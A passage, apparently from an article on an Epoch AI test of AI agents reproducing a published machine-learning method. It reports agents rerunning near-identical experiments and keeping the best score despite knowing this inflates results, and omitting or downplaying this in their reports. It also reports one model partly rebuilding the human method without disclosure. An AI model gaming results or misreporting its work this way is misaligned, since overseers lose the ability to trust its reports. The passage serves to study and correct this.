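Knowing the human method wasn't enough for the models to match its result. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released during the study, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the models' best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so, but still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore lacked some of the skill needed to carry out the idea, as well as the ability to think of it.

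The test covers one task, and its standard is hard to meet because Epoch AI compared the models with a human method that had worked well enough to publish, not with the human attempts that failed. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have scored a year ago. The test gave each problem to one agent, so it can't show what a thousand agents would have found.

It does reveal a problem that gets worse with more agents. When they stopped making progress, both models repeated almost the same training run several times and kept the best result, although they had written in their notes that this would inflate the score. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its report, and Sol left them out. Suppose a thousand agents each test a new method once, none of the methods is better than the old one, and chance typically shifts a score by about one point up or down.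 The best result will probably look more than three points better than the old method's. Rerunning the top ten would expose most such mistakes for 1% more compute, but someone has to insist on it instead of trusting the agents' reports.
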